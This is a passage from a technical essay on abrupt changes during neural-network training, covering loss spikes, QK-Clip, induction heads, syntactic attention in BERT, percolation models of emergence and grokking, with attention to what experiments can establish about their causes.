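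| End of stage | Format | Fact | Combination | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 60% | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| Mid-training | 36% | 13% | 12% | 39% |
| Context extension | 12% | 22% | 18% | 48% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 32% | 21% | 46% |

The share due to format fell from 84 to 60 per cent over almost the whole of pretraining. It then fell by 24 points over mid-training, which used less than 2 per cent as many tokens, and by another 24 over context extension. (The figure for supervised fine-tuning is not quite comparable, because it leaves out the sentence-continuation format.) These are large changes over a small part of training, but there is only one checkpoint per stage, so they may have been gradual.

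The timing doesn't establish that the longer context window caused the model to learn to verify statements. Context extension also brings a new position encoding, different documents and more training, and any of these could be responsible. Mid-training could be too, since its question-and-answer data may have brought the model close to the point where the ability appears, which it then reached in the next stage.

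The threshold makes that last possibility serious. Guessing is right half the time on true-or-false questions, so an adjusted score of 0.6 requires an average probability of 0.8. For continuing a sentence, where guessing is almost never right, an average of 0.6 is enough. Verification would therefore count as having "emerged" during context extension even if the share of facts above 0.8 had risen only from 24 to 26 per cent.

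A developer could separate the causes by starting four branches from the last mid-training checkpoint, all trained for the same number of tokens:

1. Continue with the mid-training data and the old window.
2. Change only the position encoding.
3. Add the long documents, but cut them to fit the old window.
4. Run the full context-extension stage.

If verification appeared in every branch, extra training would be enough to explain it. If it appeared only in the full stage, the developer would still need to test further combinations of changes to find out which had to occur together. Judging a seven-word sentence doesn't obviously require a 65,000-token window, so extra training or different documents seem more likely causes than the window, but only the experiment could show which is responsible.

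### Loss spikes

A loss spike is a sudden rise in the loss, usually followed by a recovery. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling language models, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can lower test scores almost to the level of guessing. PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, had roughly 20 spikes, according to *COPUS* (2026), a paper on adjusting the batch size during training. PaLM's developers restarted training from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped a few hundred batches of data, after which the spike did not recur.

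The skipped batches were not enough by themselves to cause a spike. When the developers trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint, there was no spike, so the state of the model must have mattered. The successful restarts don't prove that the data was necessary either, because skipping several hundred batches also changes every later update. Restarting with the same batches in a different order would have been a useful comparison.

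The Ling developers similarly describe the trigger as an interaction between the data and the state of the optimiser. They cancel the update that caused the spike and mix the same data back into later batches at random. If the spike persists, they lower the learning rate for that step.

A simple calculation shows how a spike can depend on the state of the model. Suppose the loss is hw²/2, where h measures how sharply it curves. The gradient is hw, so each update is

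w ← (1 − ηh)w

If the learning rate η times the curvature h is greater than 2, each jump across the valley lands the weight higher up the other side, so the next jump is larger. A learning rate that works well where the loss curves gently can therefore fail where it curves sharply. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives an example with two weights and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2, whose curvature varies from place to place. With a learning rate of 0.95, the limit on the curvature is 2/0.95, or about 2.11. In a run that starts above this limit, the loss rises tenfold within two steps without any bad data or change of settings, and the run then settles where the curvature is 2.01. It is still an open question whether spikes in large runs work this way, according to the same source.

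Adam, the most common optimiser, divides each step by a running average of the size of recent gradients. If the gradients suddenly grow, the average takes time to catch up, and the steps are too big in the meantime. Researchers training models on images paired with text found that loss spikes consistently came one to eight steps after the average became too low, and that a modified optimiser avoided them.

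*COPUS* attributes the spikes that appear when the batch size increases to the same lag, combined with the higher learning rate that its method sets at the same time. The higher rate is a convincing part of this explanation. The lag is less convincing, because larger batches average out noise and normally make gradients smaller, which would leave the running average too high and the steps too small. Raising the batch size and the learning rate in separate branches would test this. *COPUS* also reports spikes at other times, so this cannot be the only cause.

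In 2023, researchers reproduced two known kinds of instability in small transformers by training them at unusually high learning rates, and found that remedies used in large models also worked in the small ones. They could also predict some instabilities from how internal measurements grew with model size. Controlled experiments on small models require less compute, but the loss of a small model at a high learning rate may still spike for different reasons than that of a large model at a normal rate.

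### Kimi K2 and QK-Clip

One instability that small models reproduce begins in the attention heads. To set how much it draws on an earlier token, a head multiplies a "query" for the current token by a "key" for the earlier one, which gives a score called a logit. If the logits become very large, the head may put nearly all its weight on a single token, and training can become unstable.

*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI's report on a trillion-parameter model, describes this problem with an optimiser called Muon. Models learn more from each token with Muon than with the usual version of Adam, but in the developers' experiments their attention logits exploded more often. The developers suspect that this is because Muon's updates are equally large in many directions, which makes them more likely to reinforce directions that are already strong. Attention logits are computed by multiplying queries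 by keys, so growth in both compounds.

Their remedy, QK-Clip, works as follows after each update:

1. For each head, find the largest logit in the batch, S.
2. If S is no more than a threshold τ, leave the head alone.
3. Otherwise, multiply the weights that produce the queries and those that produce the keys by √(τ/S).

With a threshold of 100 and a largest logit of 400, for example, both sets of weights shrink by half, and the same inputs then give a logit of 100. (Some weights that several heads share need slightly different treatment.)

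When a model with 53 billion parameters was trained with Muon alone, its largest logits quickly passed 1,000. Kimi K2 used QK-Clip with a threshold of 100 and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. During the first 70,000 steps, 12.7 per cent of heads went over the threshold at least once, and after that none needed clipping. In a comparison on two small models, clipping at a stricter threshold of 30 had almost no effect on the loss, so it does not seem to slow learning.

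QK-Clip limits the logits by arithmetic, so the evidence for that effect is about as strong as it could be. The evidence that it prevented spikes in Kimi K2 is less direct. The developers say that logits above 1,000 usually lead to spikes, but they did not train a second trillion-parameter model without the clipping, and PaLM differs from Kimi K2 in too many ways to serve as a comparison. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a later model, says that its developers also adopted QK-Clip after seeing logits grow under Muon. This suggests that the growth is a regular effect of the optimiser rather than a quirk of one laboratory's code.

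### Signs of an engineered cause

Several signs make an engineered cause more likely, but each can mislead.

| Sign | Case where it would mislead |
|---|---|
| The change coincides with a new training stage | Olmo 3 passes the threshold for verifying statements by the end of context extension, but mid-training or extra steps may have done the work |
| The change moves when the developer moves an event | MiniCPM's improvement in test scores would follow the decay if the new data always moved with it |
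| The change disappears when the developer removes something | PaLM's spikes went away without certain batches, but the same batches were harmless from another checkpoint |
| The change occurs at the same step in every seed | The runs in *PolyPythias* mostly change state at about the same steps, although no event in the schedule marks them |
| The loss changes on every kind of text at once | Wen and colleagues' decay helped mainly with unpredictable names, so a planned cut can look like a gain in one skill |

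An engineered cause may also leave no sign near the change. For example, a team may decide before training starts to use Muon without clipping. The logits may then grow for thousands of steps before a spike appears on a day with no log entries.

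## Induction heads and syntax: changes that no schedule contains

Sometimes a log has no entry near a sudden change because there was no trigger to record. Even with fixed settings and unchanging data, a network can seem to learn almost nothing for most of a run and then improve quickly, although gradient descent adjusts the weights only slightly at each step.

### A smooth rule that produces a jump

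The simplest example has two weights. The network multiplies its input by a, then multiplies the result by b, and training should bring the product ab to a target, s. The gradient for a is proportional to b, and the gradient for b is proportional to a, so neither weight can grow much while both are close to zero. If the two start out equal, their product u = ab follows an equation solved by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*:

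du/dt = 2u(s − u)/τ

The unit of time, τ, is the inverse of the learning rate. Growth is slow when u is near zero, fastest when u is half of s, and slow again as u approaches s. With s = 1, the equation gives these times:

| Starting value of u | Reaches 10% | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.4τ | 3.5τ | 4.6τ |
| 0.000001 | 5.8τ | 6.9τ | 8.0τ |

The rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes about 2.2τ in both rows, so a starting value a thousand times smaller only delays it. Nothing happens at 5.8τ to set off the rise. Instead, u grows from the start, at first doubling about every 0.35τ, but a doubling from 0.000001 to 0.000002 has no visible effect on the loss.

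*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) compared this kind of network with one that has a single layer of weights. The single-layer network learns fastest at the start and slows down as it nears the target. With s = 1, both networks take 2.2τ to go from 10 to 90 per cent. The extra layer adds a period before the rise in which nothing seems to happen, which makes the rise look sudden even though it is no faster.

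Real data contain many associations, and the time needed to learn each is roughly inversely proportional to its strength, s. With s = 0.5 and a starting value of 0.000001, the network takes about 13τ to get halfway, instead of about 7τ. The loss can therefore fall in a series of steps as the network learns the associations from strongest to weakest. This is probably why the small network in Lee and colleagues' experiment separated animals from plants before it separated mammals from birds.

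These networks only multiply and add, so they are far too simple to model language. In their earlier paper, Saxe and colleagues found similar curves in a more realistic network trained on the same task, but cautioned that the resemblance probably depends on the task. The equation proves that a jump can happen without a trigger, but experiments are needed to determine whether a particular jump in a language model has the same origin.

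### What an induction head computes

The best-studied sudden change in language models also involves two parts that are of little use separately. Suppose the tokens so far are A B C A B. C followed B the last time B appeared, so C is a reasonable guess for the next token. An induction head makes this guess using another head in an earlier layer, which adds to each position a record of the token before it.

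| Position | Token | Preceding token, recorded by the earlier head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
| 2 | B | A |
| 3 | C | B |
| 4 | A | C |
| 5 | B | A |

The current token is the B at position 5. The induction head compares it with the records and finds a match at position 3, where the preceding token was also B. It then copies the token at position 3, C, which makes the model more likely to predict C.

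An ordinary model needs at least two layers to form an induction head, because the induction head uses the output of an earlier head. The induction rule works for any tokens, even ones that never occurred together in the training data. Researchers therefore test for induction heads by showing the model random sequences of tokens twice, so that memorised phrases can't help.

### A change in the first few billion tokens

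Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training at Anthropic, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They wanted to know how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to predict later text. They measured in-context learning by the difference, described earlier, between the loss at the 50th token of a passage and the loss at the 500th.

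Before the change, the loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 lower than at the 50th. Afterwards it was about 0.4 lower, so the model typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. The change happened between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, only 1 or 2 per cent of the way through training for the large models. Induction heads formed over the same interval. Neither change occurred in models with a single layer.

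Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions before and after the change on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. Afterwards, the model was much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". Copying explains why this prediction got worse, while a general improvement in language would not.

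Olsson and colleagues report that no scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay matches the timing of the sudden change. This is somewhat less clear for the small models, because their change came between about 1 and 3 billion tokens and the learning rate was still warming up until 1.5 billion. The warm-up can't be enough by itself, since the one-layer models had the same warm-up and no sudden change, but it could have affected the timing. A scheduled reduction in weight decay came later, at about 5 billion tokens, and left only a slight kink in the loss curves.

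An unusual batch of data probably did not cause the change. All the models trained on one dataset received the same examples in the same order, so such a batch could have affected them all at the same moment, but small models trained on a different dataset, consisting only of books, went through the same change.

A common cause is harder to rule out. Perhaps the models learned at this point to use one layer's output in another, and this led separately to induction heads and to other mechanisms that improved in-context learning. Finding that the two changes happen together, even in dozens of models, doesn't rule this out.

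### Smeared keys

Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. Normally, a head compares the current token's query with each earlier token's own key. In the altered models, the key at position j is a mixture of its own key and the one before it:

new key(j) = m × key(j) + (1 − m) × key(j − 1)

Each head learns its own value of m, between 0 and 1. In the sequence A B C A B, a head with m = 0 gives the C at position 3 the key of the B before it. The B at position 5 then matches position 3 without relying on an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues call this a smeared key.

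If induction heads cause the sudden improvement, smeared keys should make it appear in one-layer models and appear earlier in two-layer models. Both predictions were correct. Because the ordinary models used for comparison were trained in exactly the same way, the smeared keys are an engineered cause of the improvement in one-layer models and of its earlier timing in two-layer models.

The one-layer result also shows that a model can make this improvement without learning to combine layers. Ordinary deep models might still develop other mechanisms at the same time. Smeared keys make it easier to build any mechanism that depends on the previous token, not only induction heads. Olsson and colleagues rightly conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning.

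### Learning one part at a time

If the jump occurs because a model has to learn several parts together, supplying some of them in advance should shorten or remove it. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* using a method they call clamping, in which they replaced part of a network's computation with the ideal result throughout training, so the network had to learn only the rest.

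In an extension of the two-weight example, suppose every weight starts at 0.01 and their product should reach 1.

| Number of weights | Wait until the product reaches 10% | Rise from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1τ | 2.2τ |
| Two | 3.5τ | 2.2τ |
| Three | 98τ | 2.0τ |

With three weights, the rise takes about 2 per cent of the time. Fixing one weight at its final value of 1 reduces this to the two-weight problem, and fixing two nearly removes the wait. Singh and colleagues used a similar model with three interacting components to predict the effect of clamping in a transformer.

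Their transformer had two attention-only layers. Each input sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then another image of one of those characters, for which the model had to give the matching label. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so memorising them was useless. The learning rate was constant throughout, which rules out warm-up and decay as triggers.

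Without clamping, the network first learned to choose between the two labels it had just seen, so it was right half the time. Its accuracy stayed there for a while, then rose to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed. For the clamping experiments, Singh and colleagues used a version with only one active head in the second layer.

| Part supplied from the start | Change in the loss |
|---|---|
| None | A jump lasting about 200,000 iterations |
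| One earlier head's attention to the previous token | A jump much like the original |
| The whole of the first layer's contribution | A sharper jump, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | A short plateau, then a jump of about 50,000 iterations |
| The first layer's contribution and copying | Closer to a smooth fall |
| Everything except copying | A smooth fall |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts interact to produce the change: recording the previous token, matching the current token to a record, and copying the answer. Earlier explanations focused on the first two. The smooth fall in the last row is the most informative result because it shows that the network can learn copying gradually once everything else is in place.

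The shorter durations are harder to interpret. When Singh and colleagues supplied the first layer's contribution, they also separated two kinds of information that the second layer normally receives mixed together. They acknowledge that this makes the task somewhat easier, which may account for some of the reduction from 200,000 iterations to 75,000. Holding a part fixed can also slow learning severely, as it did when every head in the first layer had to attend to the previous token, probably because some of those heads normally help with copying.

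Clamping can reveal smooth learning that measurements of an ordinary run would miss. When Singh and colleagues supplied perfect matching throughout training, the network learned to copy smoothly. Researchers often track a mechanism as it forms with a progress measure, a quantity computed from the network's internals. For copying, Singh and colleagues inserted perfect matching into each checkpoint from an ordinary run and measured the loss. It still changed abruptly, which on its own would suggest that copying develops abruptly. In the ordinary run, the network had little to gain from copying until matching had begun to work.

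The study also examined why so many second-layer heads became induction heads. Removing any one of them from the finished network had almost no effect, except that removing the strongest lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point. With only one second-layer head active from the start of training, the network still solved the task, but the jump came later. The extra heads were unnecessary for the final ability but made it appear sooner, so the number of heads is another engineered cause of the jump's timing.

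### Attention to grammar

A different kind of attention forms abruptly in masked language models, which predict hidden words from the text on both sides. Chen and colleagues trained BERT, a 12-layer model of this type, with three random seeds and studied heads that focus on a word's grammatical neighbours. If "nests" is hidden in "a bird that builds ugly nests", for example, one head may attend to "builds" and another to "ugly". They measured this syntactic attention by finding the best head for each grammatical relation and counting how often its strongest link joined the right pair of words.

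The loss fell steeply around steps 20,000 to 30,000 in every seed. Syntactic attention spiked at the start of the fall. Then, while the loss was still dropping, the model suddenly improved on a grammar test, in which it should prefer "These patients do respect themselves" to the same sentence with "himself". The learning-rate warm-up had ended at step 10,000, after which the rate declined only gradually. The jumps in syntactic attention and grammar performance remained when Chen and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones.

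The order of events suggests that syntactic attention led to the grammatical ability. However, among 25 fully trained BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, those with more syntactic attention were no better at grammar. I think this is only weak evidence against a causal role. All 25 had acquired syntactic attention to a similar degree, with scores between about 38 and 46 per cent, so it could be essential to the ability without explaining the differences between the models.

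Chen and colleagues tested the causal claim by adding a term to the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × attention between grammatical neighbours

A positive λ discourages syntactic attention, and a negative λ encourages it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were as follows:

| Syntactic attention | Ordinary loss | Grammar test | General language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
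| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Discouraged for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

When Chen and colleagues discouraged syntactic attention throughout training, neither the spike in attention nor the jump in grammatical ability clearly appeared. The loss began its drop earlier than usual, at about step 6,000, and then declined more gradually. The model still learned some grammar, scoring above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Syntactic attention therefore seems necessary for the sudden gain, but not for all the grammar the model learns.

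Encouraging syntactic attention helped early in training but led to the highest loss in the table. Chen and colleagues infer that syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy, which probably relies on the meaning of more distant words. This would also explain why it helped to discourage syntactic attention for a short time. The later spike then came sooner and grew larger, although the overall benefit faded with longer training. If they discouraged it for too long, the spike never came.

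They acknowledge that the added term may have affected something closely associated with syntactic attention. One plausible candidate is distance. Grammatical neighbours are usually close together, so penalising attention between them also discourages attention to nearby words in general, and the penalised model no longer gave most of its attention to the nearest words. A useful comparison would penalise attention to words that are equally close but not grammatically related. If grammatical ability still jumped under that penalty, distance would be a much less likely explanation.

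Chen and colleagues reply that the improvement in grammar followed the spike in syntactic attention even when they changed its timing. This makes coincidence unlikely, but it doesn't separate grammar from distance, because the penalty affects both whenever it is applied.

### Data that make the change possible

A model may not learn a mechanism that its architecture permits if the training data don't favour it. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of labelled characters and varied how often each character appeared. In-context learning developed when the data were bursty, meaning that a character tended to recur within one sequence instead of being spread evenly through the dataset. Having many rare characters also helped. When the data had neither property, the models tended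 to memorise the labels.

If the model sees a character thousands of times with the same label, it can store the label in its weights. If the character is rare but has just appeared nearby, using the earlier example is more useful. Rare words in natural text often cluster in this way. An unusual surname may be absent from almost every document and then occur twenty times in one. Chan and colleagues found that a model could learn in both ways when its training data had a few common items and many rare ones, as the distribution of words does.

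Singh and colleagues used clamping to find out which part of the mechanism the data affect. More classes of character delayed the jump by making matching harder to learn, but did not affect copying. More labels also delayed the jump, but did so by making copying harder, with no effect on matching. The timing of the jump alone would not distinguish these two causes. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason that more labels did, though they did not test this.

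Data can also affect whether in-context learning lasts. Singh and colleagues cite their earlier finding that it can appear and then fade if training continues long enough. Lee and colleagues' experiment with repeated patterns showed that the timing of the data matters too.

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) used the structure of the data to try to predict when an ability will appear. They invented a language with a simple grammar and rules about which words can go together. A man can be tall and can walk, for example, but a telephone can't walk. The language had 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally into 10 classes, and each entity had 15 per cent of the properties possible for its class. A transformer trained on new examples at every step learned to produce sentences, unscramble them, and build them from given words.

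Performance on the narrower tasks began to improve suddenly once the model had learned the grammar and the rules for combining words. Lubana and colleagues define an emergent ability partly by this pattern, in which several tasks improve together as the model learns a regularity that underlies them. They also tracked measures without an all-or-nothing threshold, so the scoring method is unlikely to fully explain the sudden improvement.

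To explain the timing, they compare learning to percolation, the process by which scattered connections join into one large network. If we draw a line between an entity and a property whenever the model sees them together, the lines at first form many small, separate groups. As lines accumulate, the groups merge, and over a fairly short interval most entities become connected through shared properties. The model then has some basis for judging combinations it has never seen. If men and women share many properties, and women can walk, then men probably can too.

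For a random network of this kind, the standard mathematics puts the threshold at about

number of lines = √(entities × properties)

A class in this language has 90 entities and 1,800 possible properties, so a large connected group starts to form once lines join about 400 of the 24,300 allowed pairs. Four times as many properties would double this threshold. A real model needs to see each pair many times, so the formula is more useful for predicting how the timing of the change will shift than when the change will happen. Lubana and colleagues report that their percolation model predicts the shifts they observed when they altered the data.

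This is a stronger explanation than finding that two events happen together, because it predicts how far the change should move. But the researchers knew every rule of the language because they had written it. Nobody has a comparable list of the regularities in a web-scale dataset, and the hardest step there would be deciding what to count.

### Whether a movable change is still emergent

Developers can move or remove all of these changes, so it may seem strange to call them emergent. Induction heads don't form in a model with a single layer, and they form earlier with smeared keys and later with more labels. Penalizing syntactic attention prevents the jump in grammar. In the two-weight example, a developer can delay the change by starting with smaller weights.

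Under the definitions given earlier, induction heads can be emergent and still have an engineered cause. In an ordinary model they are emergent because no design choice specifies or schedules them, but the number of layers is an engineered cause of their formation. The architecture explains why a two-layer model improved and a one-layer model didn't, but the two-layer model improved at 2 billion tokens rather than 500 million because of what it had learned in between.

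The learning-rate cut in the invented run is scheduled for step 80,000 and comes then whatever the data, the seed or the number of layers. But induction heads form earlier or later when any of several choices changes how easily the model can learn to match and copy.

A developer who understood all this could effectively schedule induction heads by choosing settings that produce them on a particular date. I think the date would then be engineered, in the sense of intended, but gradient descent would still have to construct the heads. A developer could also build in part of the mechanism directly. In their clamped networks, Singh and colleagues specified the perfect matching themselves, but the networks still had to learn copying, so the ability was partly engineered and partly emergent.

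### Evidence from larger models

The causal evidence is strongest in the smallest models. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning disappeared. Most transformers also have feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, and these make it harder to isolate what a head contributes. Olsson and colleagues grade their own evidence as follows:

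| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, from correlations and knowledge of the mechanism |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, from correlations |

Each run of the large models had only 14 or 15 checkpoints, each at about twice the step of the one before. One was at 2.15 billion tokens, for example, and the next was at about twice that. With so few checkpoints, two changes can easily appear to coincide. No heads were removed from these models to test their effect, either. A large model has many more heads that could combine across layers, so mechanisms other than induction might account for much of the improvement.

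"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes induction heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that do more than repeat text. One head attends to the corresponding word in another language during translation. Another helps to classify pairs of words such as "June lion" and "blue cherry" by placing about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier examples of the same type. Both also pass the test with repeated random tokens. This makes it plausible that induction heads contribute to sophisticated in-context learning, but a few selected heads can't show how much they contribute.

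The score also doesn't reflect everything that happens later in training. It stays near 0.4 from the smallest multi-layer models to the largest, and from just after the change until the end of the run. But the loss at the 50th token keeps falling, and a further reduction of 0.4 is probably harder to achieve from a lower starting point. Other mechanisms may therefore come to produce part of this reduction without changing the score.

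Researchers can look for such hidden changes with the local learning coefficient, λ, which Barez and colleagues include in their survey's mathematical background. It describes how much the weights can vary near a solution without raising the loss much. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, ignoring a possible logarithmic factor.

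The learning coefficient λ is 1 for two weights with the bowl-shaped loss x² + y². For the loss (1 − ab)², every pair of weights whose product is 1 works equally well, so the low-loss region is a long strip and λ is only ½. A sudden shift in λ suggests that the model has moved to a different kind of solution, even if the loss is smooth. Like other measurements of an unaltered run, λ can show when a change happened but not what caused it.

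Interventions during training would give better evidence, and for induction heads they need not be expensive. The change comes so early that a researcher could stop after about 5 billion tokens. By the Olmo 3 developers' figures, pretraining their 32-billion-parameter model that far would cost roughly $2,500, so ten pairs of runs with and without smeared keys would cost about $50,000. Clamping takes more compute per step, but Singh and colleagues point out that the model learns the separate parts much faster than the whole.

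The same runs could test the effect of warm-up, which may matter more in recent models. If induction heads in the smaller Olmo 3 model form between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, this is between about steps 600 and 1,250, well before its 2,000-step warm-up ends.

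## Grokking: delayed generalisation that depends on the settings

When induction heads form, a model usually improves on its training text and on new text at the same time. Some small networks instead learn to answer every training question correctly, appear to learn nothing more for a long time, and only then start to answer questions they have never seen. Researchers call this grokking. Nobody schedules the late improvement, but ordinary training settings can cause it, change when it happens or prevent it, and researchers have proposed at least four of these settings as the cause.

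### Half of a division table

Power, Burda and colleagues first reported the effect in *Grokking* (2022), using arithmetic modulo 97, where only the remainder after division by 97 counts. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. They trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on a random half of the 9,312 entries in the full division table and tested it on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 49 comes after 48.

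The network got almost all the training entries right in under 1,000 steps. On the other half of the table, it showed very little sign of learning before step 100,000, and its accuracy approached 100 per cent only near step 1,000,000. By then, at 512 entries per step, it had gone through its training data about 110,000 times.

Power and colleagues plotted this run on a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis, the rise between steps 100,000 and 1,000,000 could take up to nine tenths of the run, so the delay is more remarkable than the speed. Later experiments produced quicker rises.

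The length of the delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues also used a table showing the results of combining rearrangements of five objects. When they trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing one percentage point of data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, cutting the share from 30 to 25 per cent multiplies the number of steps by five to eight. With much larger shares, accuracy on the training and unseen entries rose almost together.

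With weight decay, the network needed less than half as much data to generalise as it did with most of the other changes Power and colleagues tried. They switched weight decay off in their best-known example, the million-step run, to show how late generalisation can begin. Grokking can therefore occur without weight decay, which rules out the simplest version of the claim that weight decay causes it.

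### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one of these networks learns. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. Training ran for 40,000 epochs with fairly strong weight decay.

The algorithm treats addition as rotation. Imagine a dial with 113 marks. Turning it by a marks and then by b marks leaves the pointer at a + b, and going past the last mark takes care of the remainder. The network does this in three steps, for an angle w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number:

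1. It represents a and b by the sines and cosines of wa and wb.
2. It combines them using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With a single value of k, the correct answer scores 1 and the two closest wrong answers score 0.998, which leaves almost no margin. The network used five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the results. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

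Nanda and colleagues checked this by altering the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 per cent. This is strong evidence that the finished network relies on these frequencies, but other networks that grok may use a different method. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) did not find the usual circular arrangement of numbers in a model with only 12,000 parameters.

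### Progress before the jump

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for traces of it at earlier checkpoints, using two progress measures. Restricted loss is computed with only the five frequencies kept in the output, so it falls as the algorithm becomes able to do the task alone. Excluded loss is computed on the training data with those frequencies removed. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm.

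| Period | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High and flat |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The algorithm therefore developed for about 8,000 epochs before the network's answers to unseen pairs improved much. During that time, the part of the network that had memorised the training pairs was still pushing those answers in the wrong direction.

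A gradual handover from memorisation to the algorithm can make the probability of the right answer jump. Suppose, for example, that the algorithm adds g to the logit of the right answer, memorisation adds m to the logit of a wrong one, and g + m stays at 20. If we ignore all other answers, the probability of the right one is 1/(1 + e^(m − g)). It is 12 per cent when g is 9 and 88 per cent when g is 11, so most of the rise happens during a tenth of the handover. But the loss would fall steadily from the start. In the real network, the loss on unseen pairs also stayed flat and then dropped, which suggests that the handover sped up. The sum of the squared weights also fell sharply during clean-up.

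These measures can be computed only after training, because they rely on the five frequencies in the finished network, and runs with other seeds settle on different ones. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict when the jump will come, and that finding the algorithm took a lot of manual work. The measures also don't identify what causes grokking. To investigate the cause, Nanda and colleagues varied the weight decay. Grokking took longer with less weight decay and did not happen with none.

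### Efficient and inefficient solutions

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose an explanation for this effect of weight decay in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. Once a network gets every training answer right, it can still lower its loss by making its logits larger, which usually requires larger weights. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it favours whichever internal mechanism, or circuit, produces the largest logits for a given size of weights. Varma and colleagues call such a circuit efficient.

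They argue that grokking happens when a general method is more efficient than memorisation but slower to learn. To test whether these conditions are enough, they built a simulation from two lookup tables, one that generalises and one that memorises. The strength of each table was a product of two trainable numbers, as in the two-weight network described earlier, so a small starting value made one table slow to learn. The simulation grokked when both conditions held. When they made the generalising table less efficient, it never took over, and when both tables were equally fast, there was no delay.

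A larger dataset should affect the two circuits differently, because a memorising circuit has to store every extra training example while a general method can stay the same. Varma and colleagues confirmed this in transformers. Networks trained on random answers, which can only be memorised, needed larger weights to reach the same logits as the dataset grew, but networks that had learned the general method did not.

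There should then be a critical dataset size below which memorisation is more efficient. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that a network that had already grokked would lose its ability to generalise if training continued on a small enough subset of the same data. They observed this effect and called it ungrokking. Accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 100 per cent to nearly zero when the subset was below a certain size, which was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried. Ordinary forgetting is a less natural explanation, because the network received no new examples that could overwrite what it had learned.

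They also looked for semi-grokking, in which a network trained near the critical dataset size improves late but only partly. At least 6 of the 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs clearly ended this way. This supports their theory less strongly than ungrokking does, because the theory allowed semi-grokking but did not require it.

Varma and colleagues regard the fact that grokking can occur without weight decay as the biggest limitation of their account. They suggest that gradient descent tends to favour efficient circuits even without weight decay, and that weight decay reinforces this tendency.

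### Starting weights and output scale

A different explanation starts from the size of the weights as a whole. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trained networks while holding the total size of their weights fixed. Above a certain size, the training loss was close to zero, but the test loss was lowest only near a critical size, w꜀. A network that starts with larger weights can therefore fit its training data quickly and then generalise only after weight decay has shrunk it. If γ is the rate of decay and w₀ the starting size, the wait is

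t = ln(w₀/w꜀)/γ

so halving the weight decay should double it. Liu and colleagues found this inverse relationship in a small network that learned to imitate another.

They then produced grokking on ordinary data. With larger starting weights and 1,000 images of handwritten digits instead of the usual 60,000, a network fitted the images long before it could classify new ones. A film-review classifier with starting weights six times the usual size showed a weaker delay. By contrast, holding the weights at a small fixed size almost eliminated grokking in arithmetic.

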